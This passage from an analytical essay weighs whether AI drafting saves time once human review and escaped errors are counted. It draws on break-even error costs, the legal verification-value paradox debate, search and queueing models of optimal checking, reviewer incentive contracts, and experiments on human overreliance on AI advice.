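### What an escaped error would have to cost

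GDPval's speedups assume that review catches every bad draft. Real reviewers miss some, so a figure for time saved is incomplete without a count of escaped errors. Since a minute and an error are different things, comparing them requires a price. Lijo's solution is to calculate the price at which the time saved is exactly cancelled, called the *break-even error cost* here:

break-even error cost = time saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

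Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, beyond those that escape when people do the work by hand. Over a hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so the saving is gone if each extra error takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. At four hours per error, the hundred tasks still save 1,080 minutes, but at twenty hours they take 1,800 minutes longer than they would by hand.

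The idea comes from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. People with different stakes can use the same measurement. Avoiding a wrong colour on an internal slide is worth far less than ten hours, while avoiding a wrong dose in a letter to a patient could be worth far more. If AI saves time and reduces errors, there is no trade-off. If it takes longer but reduces errors, the test is reversed, and AI is worth using when avoiding an error is worth more than the break-even figure.

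The same division shows whether a shortcut is worth taking. The analyst who skimmed the brief in Lijo's example finished 28 minutes sooner than the careful one and left in two wrong figures. If every draft contained two such errors, skimming would save time overall only if each error took less than 14 minutes to deal with.

The break-even error cost is hard to use precisely, because escaped errors are rare and firms seldom count them. Suppose an audit of 100 finished tasks finds three errors, and the same work done by hand would have had none. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the break-even error cost between about 210 and 2,900 minutes. The average time lost to an escaped error is just as uncertain, because one disaster can dominate it. If two errors take half an hour each to fix and the third takes four weeks of full-time work, the average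 is more than 50 hours.

The result also depends on whose time is counted. If a firm bears only a tenth of the time lost to its errors, it saves time overall in the example until an error wastes 6,000 minutes in total. When an error wastes between 600 and 6,000 minutes, the firm saves time but everyone combined loses time, which illustrates premise 5.

### The verification-value paradox

In October 2025, Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, proposed the verification-value paradox, the strongest published version of premise 2. His formula subtracts the cost of verification from the gain in efficiency, much like *H* − *P* − *C*, but it includes salaries and other costs as well as time. He expects the difference to be negligible for much legal work.

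The argument begins with two flaws in AI models. A model learns patterns in its training text rather than the facts behind them, so nothing ensures that what it writes is true. Users also can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't use its workings to judge which answers to trust. Yuvaraj doesn't expect either flaw to disappear soon, and he doubts that automated checkers solve the problem, because they may have the same flaws.

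Yuvaraj's next premise is that professional duty requires lawyers to "exhaustively verify" anything an AI model produces, and that checking matters more when the output is more important. He accepts that AI can still be useful in some contexts.

The duty may be less strict than that. *From Process to Evidence* cites a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion under which the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This may make little practical difference for now, because the paper also finds that the evidence lawyers would need about their tools doesn't exist.

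The larger problem is inferring how long a check takes from the duty to check, which determines only how thorough the check has to be. The net value is near zero only if a thorough check takes about as long as doing the work by hand, and neither the two flaws nor the duty implies that.

*Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an Above the Law commentary that agrees with Yuvaraj, gives the example of a lawyer who uses an AI system for research that would take ten hours by hand. The answer cites 25 cases, and she has to confirm that each one exists and supports the point. By the commentary's guess, this could take eight hours or more. Eight hours works out to about 19 minutes per case. Ignoring the time for prompting and repairs, how much time she saves depends on how long each case takes to check.

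| Minutes per citation | Total checking time | Time saved out of 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 h 5 min | 7 h 55 min |
| 19 | 7 h 55 min | 2 h 5 min |
| 24 | 10 h | none |

Checking a citation might take only five minutes if the tool points to a paragraph that plainly states the rule, but twenty-four minutes may not be enough to read a long judgment and decide whether its reasoning applies to different facts. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) confirms that checking only whether the cases exist isn't enough, but predicts that tools that separate easy citations from difficult ones could still shorten the review.

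Ramirez (2025) argues in *The paradox of the value of verification*, a post for the Spanish legal profession, that verification takes more effort as the delegated task becomes more complex. That is very likely true, but complex tasks also take longer by hand. The paradox holds only if *C* grows as fast as *H*, and Ramirez gives no reason to think it does.

### The reply from practice

The rebuttal that Slaw published in November 2025 concludes that there is no paradox, mainly because editing is faster than writing. It assumes that the lawyer starts with a draft of "60% quality" and goes straight to refinement and strategy. But the time saved also depends on how long the lawyer takes to check the draft. If "60% quality" means that 40% of the work remains, the lawyer would be at most 2.5 times as fast even if checking took no time, and no faster if checking the draft took as long as writing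 it would have.

Slaw also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they cite, and reuse old arguments along with their citations. If so, an AI draft needs less checking to match ordinary legal work. But a citation copied from a colleague's old brief normally refers to a real case, so not reading the case is riskier when the citation comes from an AI model. Yuvaraj could also reply that he is describing what lawyers owe to the court, whatever they do in practice.

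The rebuttal is less convincing when it says that the paper's only evidence against specialized legal AI is one South African start-up. A reader's comment below the article quotes a passage in which Yuvaraj says that studies have repeatedly found invented material in tools built for law, including those of the large research companies Westlaw and Lexis. The rebuttal is right, though, that general-purpose chatbots are a poor test of what lawyers could gain from better tools, and that the paper spends only one paragraph on lawyers who never go to court, such as those who draft contracts from their firm's own templates and have few citations to check.

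Slaw's last objection is that Yuvaraj assumes the technology won't improve. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives Yuvaraj some support, finding that the rate of false legal citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT. But it tested general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether specialized tools are improving. Even if the error rate fell steeply, reviewers would mostly save time on correcting errors rather than on checking for them.

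### Which savings survive a thorough review

AI still saves time after review when the reviewer can check the draft against a reliable existing reference, as with a code change covered by good tests, a contract built from a familiar template, or a letter restating facts from a short file. It also saves time on GDPval's average task if the draft is usable, since a full review still leaves 290 of the 404 minutes saved. For work like this, premise 2 is false, and a firm can require thorough checking and still benefit from AI.

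Other tasks save time only if review takes less time. The 40-minute task with the 35-minute check is one example, and the research memo is another if each case takes 24 minutes to read properly. Unless better tools shorten the reading, the lawyer has to accept a less thorough check to save time, and the break-even error cost shows whether that is reasonable. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot. The same memo could therefore need only a quick look as background for a meeting but a full reading if it supports a court filing.

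On some tasks, the model fails so often that reviewing its drafts takes more time than the good ones save, as with GPT-4o on GDPval. Gəruslu cites software practitioners who say that overseeing AI sometimes takes more effort than it saves, although the evidence is eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar material.

Tasks that depend on completeness are another case, and better models may not help much with them. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a draft doesn't show whether the model missed a controlling case, so the only way to find out is to do the research again. If a lawyer asks an AI system whether any authority goes against her client, a thorough check takes at least as long as the original search, and without one she still doesn't know the answer.

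## Mathematical models of how much to check

Reviewing a draft takes time, as does dealing later with any errors the reviewer missed. The total time is smallest somewhere between sending every draft unread and studying each one for days. Lijo has worked out where that point lies for one reviewer with one draft, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, did so for a team with other work waiting. Both models assume a reviewer who minimizes this total time, so they can show what sensible checking looks like and what would distort it, but not how people behave.

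### Searching for one error

Lijo treats checking as a search, using a theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Someone who looks steadily, with no good idea where the target is, has the same chance of finding it in each new minute. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds the error 63% of the time, a 10-minute check 86% and a 15-minute check 95%.

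The best checking time also depends on three other quantities: the probability *q* that a draft contains an error, the *R* minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and the *c* minutes of anyone's time that a missed error takes up later. Catching an error therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600 (ten hours).

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ, so on average it saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes. It is worth spending only if that comes to more than one minute, which means that *q* must be above

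*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

In the example this is 5/590, or 0.85%. If fewer than about one draft in 118 contains an error, the reviewer does better by sending every draft unread.

Above that rate, checking pays at first and then pays less and less. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error nobody has found yet is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). The reviewer should stop when this has fallen to *q*†, which happens after

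*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for four error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of catching an error that is there | Errors escaping per 1,000 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

### Faster before cleaner

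The last column shows that the finished work contains exactly as many errors when the AI's error rate is 1% as when it is 10%. The reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk, *q*†, and a better draft starts closer to it, so the improvement saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but removes no errors from the finished work. The finished work has fewer errors only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, where the reviewer no longer checks the drafts and every remaining error escapes.

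If workers use the saved time to do more tasks, the number of escaped errors can rise. Suppose prompting and waiting take 5 minutes per task. At a 10% error rate, a worker finishes about 26 tasks in an eight-hour day, and 22 errors escape in 100 working days. At a 5% error rate, she finishes nearly 34 tasks a day, and 28 errors escape in the same period.

In this model, a reviewer whose catch rate drops from 92% to 15% (third column) has responded correctly to better drafts, but a manager could mistake the drop for negligence.

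Checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so every tenfold reduction in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above *q*†. If an escaped error does enough harm, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, even though the benchmark score rises much less.

Making errors easier to find does more for quality. If links to sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, *q*† halves. At a 10% error rate, the best check then takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and only 4.2 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. At a 1% error rate, the best check lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking now finds enough errors to justify the extra time. If reviewers spend more time checking after a firm introduces a good checking tool, that doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong.

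### The price of over-trust

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Suppose instead that she believes it is 1% when it is 10%. She checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and, counting the repairs she no longer makes, finishes about 12 minutes sooner. But 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft. The net loss to everyone combined is about 33.5 minutes per draft, but the reviewer's own records show only the 12 minutes she saved.

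Lijo gives a general formula for this loss. If a reviewer believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, but still does some checking, the total loss per draft is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

For *m* = 10 and κ = 5, this gives the 33.5 minutes. Under-trust loses much less time. A reviewer who thinks that all the drafts contain an error, when 10% do, checks for almost 24 minutes and loses 7 minutes per draft overall. A manager who looks only at working time would criticize her and praise the over-trusting reviewer, who causes nearly five times the loss.

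The exact checking time depends on the search formula. But Lijo proves that, no matter how the chance of finding an error grows with time, a reviewer who trusts the AI more checks for the same time or less and lets through at least as many errors.

Tenfold over-trust does less damage when the AI is better. At a true error rate of 5%, the over-trusting reviewer doesn't check at all and the loss is about 16 minutes. At 1%, the loss is only a few seconds. But trust may change as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges a model with a 10% error rate. Checking, repairs and time lost later to missed errors then add up to about 18 minutes per draft. A new model halves the error rate and impresses her so much that she stops checking. The time lost later is now 5% of 600 minutes, or 30 minutes per draft, so the total is higher with the better model.

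Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar reversal in a different model, where a worker with limited time decides how many projects to take on and how much effort to put into each. If workers overrate the AI, they reduce their effort too quickly, and over some range a larger AI system lowers what they and the AI achieve together. If they underrate it, results still improve with a larger system, but more slowly. Correcting workers' beliefs is particularly valuable when they overrate the AI. When they underrate it, correcting them can reduce the firm's profit, because the firm pays for the AI on every project and was benefiting from workers who put more effort into fewer projects.

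### When other work is waiting

In Lijo's model, a minute of checking counts as one minute of lost time. More time is lost in a busy team, because everything in the queue waits a minute longer.

Bartolucci and Vivo imagine tasks arriving at random, λ (lambda) of them per hour on average, at a team that handles one at a time. *T* is the total human time that a task takes, including review and any later rework that comes back to the same team. E[*T*] is the average of *T*, and E[*T*²] is the average of its square. The team is busy for a share ρ (rho) of the time, where ρ = λE[*T*]. The average wait before the team starts on a task is then

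*W* = λE[*T*²] / (2(1 − ρ))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result from the 1930s. As the team gets closer to being busy all the time, 1 − ρ in the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Long tasks lengthen the wait disproportionately because task time is squared in the numerator. A two-hour task is twice as likely as a one-hour task to be under way when new work arrives, and that work then waits twice as long on average for it to finish.

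AI-assisted work may have just this pattern, with many quick tasks and a few very slow ones. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the team reviews each draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes and returns as rework, which takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The average time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. These are the waiting times from the formula:

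| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min |
| 0.76 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min |
| 0.9 | 4 h 57 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13 h 45 min |

When tasks arrive at an average rate of one every two hours, AI saves nine minutes of work per task but makes each task wait nine minutes longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and slower queues the "variance wedge". A firm that records only the average time spent working on each task wouldn't notice it. When the team is nearly overloaded, AI shortens the wait, because the lower average work time matters more than the occasional long repair.

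Congestion also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that the reviewer glances at each draft and estimates the chance that it contains an error, using clues such as vague citations or an unusual request. If *K* is the loss from an escaped error and θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, including the delay to everything in the queue, she should check only drafts whose estimated risk is above

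θκ/*K*

with κ still the average time to find an error. (Bartolucci and Vivo's own κ is the inverse of this.) The formula is Lijo's *q*† with a price on time. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread, and the drafts above the threshold get shorter checks too.

In the numerical example, the same number of tasks arrives each hour, but the mix of drafts becomes riskier. Riskier drafts need more review and cause more rework, so the queue lengthens and θ triples. The threshold for checking a draft rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error, which would previously have been checked for about half an hour, now gets no check. The reviewer raises her threshold just when more of the drafts are bad because she accounts for the delay to other work, not because of complacency or misplaced trust.

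Patent offices provide some evidence that time pressure weakens review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may also change other parts of an examiner's work, so this isn't a clean test of time pressure, but neither AI nor the quality of drafts played any part in the result.

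### Can AI relieve an overloaded team?

The team in the example can handle at most one task an hour by hand, so if 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the queue grows indefinitely. Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions under which AI can stop this growth.

AI must first reduce the total human time per task, which is the review time plus the chance of an escaped error times the average rework time. Here that is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours. If more than about 21% of drafts had an escaped error, rather than 15%, the total would exceed an hour and AI would add to the overload, however quickly it wrote the drafts.

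The team must also use AI for enough of its tasks to keep up with new ones. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, that means at least 61% of them. If 1.2 arrive per hour, even using AI for all of them isn't enough, because each hour would bring 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 hours of work.

A firm can easily get the first condition wrong if another team or a customer deals with the errors. The firm then measures half an hour per task, and AI appears to double the team's capacity. The firm doesn't count the other 0.35 hours per task that those people spend on the errors.

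If the number of drafts keeps growing, hiring more reviewers delays overload but doesn't prevent it. Naito calculates that when the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

The queueing model simplifies a great deal. It treats all reviewers as one team, though AI may take work from junior staff and add to the load on a few senior ones. It also assumes that tasks arrive at random but at a steady average rate, whereas real work often comes in bursts around deadlines, which makes waits longer. Nobody has yet fitted the model to a firm's records, which would require tracking finished work long enough to see which of it comes back.

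### Paying people to stay alert

In both models, reviewers choose the amount of checking that minimizes the stated costs. An employer usually can't see how hard a reviewer looked, so it can reward only the results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have shown that rewarding reviewers this way gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarizes their finding in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

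Suppose a check catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $5, and the employer pays her a bonus for each correct piece of work. She gets the bonus without checking whenever the AI was right, so checking helps her only when it was wrong. For checking to be worth her effort, the bonus has to be at least $5 divided by the error rate. That is $50 when 10% of drafts contain an error, $500 at 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. Since nearly all the work is correct, the employer pays the bonus nearly every time.

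In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that under any payment that rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers at a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*. The cost is also unbounded under more elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy, although the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*q*.

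For many tasks this isn't a problem, because a check isn't worth the effort. If a missed error costs $2,000 and one draft in a thousand contains an error, a check is worth $2 but takes $5 of effort. The paradox arises when errors are more expensive. At the same error rate, a check is worth the effort once an error costs over $5,000, but paying the bonus is worthwhile only if an error costs over $5 million. Between those figures, the check should happen, but the employer has no reason to pay for it. Bastani and Cachon expect firms in this position to hold back advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

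Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative. If it could, a $5,000 fine for an escaped error would create the same incentive as the bonus, and the employer would almost never have to collect it. Few employees could afford such a fine, but a professional who can lose her licence faces a similar penalty.

One proposed way to keep reviewers checking is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known error into 5% of drafts and pays the reviewer $100 for each one she catches, a check earns her $5 on average, however accurate the AI is. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

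### What the results depend on

Lijo's exact results assume that the reviewer knows the error rate, that a draft contains at most one error that matters, and that she reads for the planned time even after finding it. Dropping the last assumption changes little. If she stops once she finds the error, 8.4 errors escape per 1,000 drafts when 2% of drafts are faulty, and 6.0 when 30% are, so slightly more errors escape with a better model. Using a different search formula changes the results more, because checking time then no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate.

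The one-error assumption suits a short reply to a patient better than a long report. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a document with several false claims, where a reviewer checks a fixed number of claims at random. If 2 of 10 claims are false and she checks 5, she misses both false ones 22% of the time. If 2 of 80 are false and she still checks 5, she misses both 88% of the time. Suppose half of all documents contain two false claims and the rest contain none. A 10-claim document that passes then has an 82% chance of being sound, while an 80-claim document that passes has a 53% chance, barely above the 50% chance before checking. To be 80% sure of the longer document, she would have to check 40 claims instead of 5.

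Lijo's model gives a similar result. If a draft is eight times as long and still contains at most one error, κ rises from 5 minutes to about 40 and *q*† from 0.85% to 6.8%. At a 10% error rate, the best check takes about 15.5 minutes, only a quarter longer than for the short draft, and eight times as many errors escape. A firm that lets coding agents submit very large pull requests should therefore expect more errors to escape, even if reviewers check each one for the optimal amount of time.

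Reviewers rarely know the error rate either, and it can change without warning. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models an automatic check that uses few resources but becomes unreliable when a tool it shares with the drafting system breaks. The reviewer sees only an occasional warning sign. In simulations, she needed about five steps on average to become 90% sure that something was wrong when the sign appeared 30% of the time after the fault, and about one step when it appeared 99% of the time. Once her suspicion is strong enough, she should switch to an independent check that uses more resources, or stop checking if that check would use more than it saves. A human reviewer who has stopped checking also no longer sees the errors that would show she needs to start again.

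Their model also shows why the later cost of an error may not be a fixed number like *c*. Suppose each step in a long chain of work introduces a new error 5% of the time and passes on any inherited errors that checks don't catch. If checks catch 80% of inherited errors, about 6% of the work is faulty in the long run. If they catch 20%, about 21% is faulty. Without checks, all of it eventually becomes faulty.

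Independence matters partly because a reviewer can't find errors that come from a misconception she shares with the drafter. Suppose a fifth of the errors are of this kind. In Lijo's example, about 28 errors per 1,000 drafts then escape review at a 10% error rate, and 18 at a 5% rate. A better model does make the work cleaner in this case, because it makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer would never have caught.

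Errors in different drafts should also be independent, so that they tend to cancel out. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives the example of readers who rely on an AI summary of what most scientific papers on a question conclude. If careful researchers work separately and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right. Papers written by the same AI all give the same answer, so once they make up more than 37.5% of the total, the summary is right only when that AI is. If reviewers also reject half of the careful papers that disagree with the AI, this threshold falls to about 17%.

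### Good and bad reasons to check less

In Lijo's example with a 10% error rate, the best check took 12.3 minutes. At least four different changes could cut that time to 0.8 minutes.

| Why the reviewer checks for only 0.8 minutes | True error rate | Errors escaping per 1,000 drafts | What would restore the right amount of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drafts have improved tenfold | 1% | 8.5 | Nothing, it is already right |
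| She wrongly believes they have improved tenfold | 10% | 85 | Telling her the true error rate |
| A long queue or a savings target makes each minute of checking ten times as costly to her | 10% | 85 | More reviewers, fewer drafts or a lower target |
| She counts only a tenth of the loss from an escaped error | 10% | 85 | Making her answer for the whole loss |

A manager who measured only the time spent checking could not tell the four cases apart. Less checking is justified in the first, because errors have become rarer and no more of them escape. The claim about AI's business case concerns the third and fourth, where the drafts have not improved and the pressure comes from the queue, the promised saving or the fact that somebody else bears the consequences. A firm could correct over-trust without changing its business case, although it may be slow to do so if it profits from the apparent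 saving.

The fourth case can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, while the institution has its own, larger stake in success. In the paper's illustration, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker alone gets 75% right. A worker who would spend 3 units of effort on the task, and who is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, gains by handing it over. Success is worth 14 units more to him than failure, so he loses 1.4 units on average from the lower success rate but saves 3 units of effort, a net gain of 1.6. Success is worth 26 units more than failure to the institution, so it loses 2.6 units and values his saved effort at only 0.9, a net loss of 1.7. Huang and colleagues also find that a more accurate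 AI can make this worse for some workers, because they then have less reason to check.

The third case is harder to judge. Delay is a drawback, as the general practices handling prescriptions showed, and Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer does the best she can with the queue she has. But the queue's length depends on how many drafts the firm generates and how many reviewers it employs. If the firm cut its staff because it expected AI to save time, the reviewer's choice may be reasonable while the firm's may not be.

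Checking less can also be right when errors do less harm, as with the tool built for a dozen friends, even though more errors escape. Apart from that case, the number of escaped errors distinguishes the first row of the table from the other three. To distinguish those three from each other, we need an experiment that changes one cause at a time.

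## Experiments on how people and AI systems check drafts

To test what leads to lighter checking, researchers have separately varied the effort a check takes, the money that depends on the answer, the time available and what reviewers believe about the AI's error rate. Other researchers have timed people working with and without AI, which is relevant to premise 2, that thorough checking uses up most of the time saved on some tasks.

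### Making a check easier

In early experiments on AI advice, showing people an explanation along with the AI's answer didn't stop them from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of those experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The AI explained its estimate by listing ingredients, but guessing and adding up the calories in each one was no easier than guessing the total.

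To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The researchers counted how often people accepted a wrong exit.

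In the first study, with 340 people, those who saw only the AI's choice accepted more wrong exits when the maze grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at these sizes, but on 50 by 50 mazes people accepted fewer wrong exits with it. In a second study, people instead got written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

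The AI was equally accurate throughout, and participants got no feedback during the main task that might have changed their trust in it. The differences therefore came from the effort of checking. This supports the mechanism behind premise 4, that people skip checks that take too much effort. It also fits Lijo's model, which predicts that making errors easier to find improves the finished work. But maze solutions are unusually easy to review, because it is unambiguous whether a path crosses a wall.

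### Raising the stakes

In their fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the bonus for correct answers. The 114 participants solved large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, which is consistent with premise 5, that people who bear more of the loss from an error check more. But the highlighted path, which made checking easier, had a larger effect than the higher bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model).

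Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask an AI declined 6%. Access to the AI also made people more confident. In a later experiment with no money at stake, the average confidence rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

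Three of the experiments added a small stake for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results from the experiment that reminded them of the stake before every question:

| | Questions declined | Answers right | Requests for AI advice, out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no stake | 32% | 28% | – |
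| No AI, stake | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI, no stake | 2% | 11% | 5.3 |
| AI, stake | 8% | 16% | 4.5 |

Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful with the AI, but they still did much worse than people without it. The result is better evidence about trust than about checking, because participants who doubted the AI's answer had little except memory to check it against.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. *Raising the Stakes*, a 2025 paper on reliance in human-AI decision-making, reports a trend toward more deference to wrong AI advice when the stakes were higher. People who took longer to decide were better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. PsyPost describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave tested a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback on 450 people solving puzzles. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, neither incentives nor time pressure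 eliminated the tendency of Shaw and Nave's participants to follow the AI when it was wrong.

One possible explanation is that higher stakes make people want the right answer but don't help them find it. Someone who can trace a path through a maze will put in more effort, but someone who thinks the AI knows more than she does, and has no good way to check, may rely on it more. If so, holding reviewers accountable for errors they miss will work best where they also have a workable way to find them.

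### Working against the clock

Time pressure is the closest laboratory equivalent of the pressure in premise 4. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later when they could see an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

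The experts' estimates generally improved with AI, and the time limit did less harm than when they worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's. The time limit didn't make these switches more common, but it made the errors larger because the experts moved closer to the AI's figure. Even then, their own earlier estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's did.

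Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two experiments on AI support in medical emergencies that also seem to conflict. When people saw the AI's prediction first, those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. When people made their own decision first, those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, people who were short of time tended to stick with whatever came first. Reviewers normally see the AI draft before forming their own view, so time pressure should make them more likely to accept it.

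Some researchers consider it well established that time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of reliance and tests it on programmers building web applications, 20 with a one-hour limit and 20 with four hours. The paper argues that a good measure should give higher scores to the group with less time. This is a reasonable way to validate a measure, but it assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it can't be independent evidence for that effect.

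These experiments mostly record whether people end up with their own answer or the AI's, which is only indirect evidence about thoroughness. A pathologist who moves toward the AI's estimate may have looked less carefully at the image, or may have looked just as carefully and given the AI's estimate more weight. To test whether a longer queue makes reviewers check for fewer possible errors, researchers would have to record which sources the reviewers open and which figures they compare.

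### Consultants on a task the AI gets wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment in which people with AI were faster and more often wrong. They gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo gives these results:

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% |
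| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 min | 60.0% |

The consultants who had been introduced to prompting were the fastest and the least accurate. Compared with the group without AI, they saved 11.5 minutes per task and gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved would be cancelled out if each additional wrong answer took about 47 minutes to correct, or 49 minutes for the group given GPT-4 without the introduction to prompting. Most wrong recommendations to a client would take longer than that to undo.

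The experiment only partly supports premise 2. It shows that the time saved came with more escaped errors, but not how long a thorough check would have taken or why the consultants checked too little. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or seen no reason to work harder on an exercise with no real client. Lijo suggests repeating the experiment with different stakes, or telling participants how often the model fails on the task.

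On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants in the same research were faster *and* produced better work. Lijo has collected results from other trials that also measured both time and quality:

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Programming a simple web server | 56% less | Success rate 7 points higher, which could be chance |
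| Physicians reasoning about patient cases | About 2 minutes more per case | Scores 6.5% higher |

The first three rows count against any general version of premise 2. People finished much sooner with work at least as good, so they can't have spent all the time they saved on checking. The web server was easy to check because the programmers could see the automatic tests it had to pass. The physicians took longer and did better, which is the reverse of the trade-off the claim predicts.

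### Developers with and without AI

Some of these tasks were artificial, and real projects may be harder for AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the evaluation group METR that used real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to shorten the work by 24% and afterwards believed that it had shortened it by 20%.

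The trial is a good test of premise 2 because the projects had high standards. Another developer typically reviewed each pull request, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer asked for. A developer who skimmed an AI draft would probably have had to spend recorded time fixing it later.

Even so, checking doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the developers and found that, when AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes, and removing them would still leave the task about 8 minutes longer than without AI. Some of the time the developers spent reading or testing code may also have been checking, but premise 1 fails more obviously here, because AI didn't speed up the production of acceptable code.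 The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

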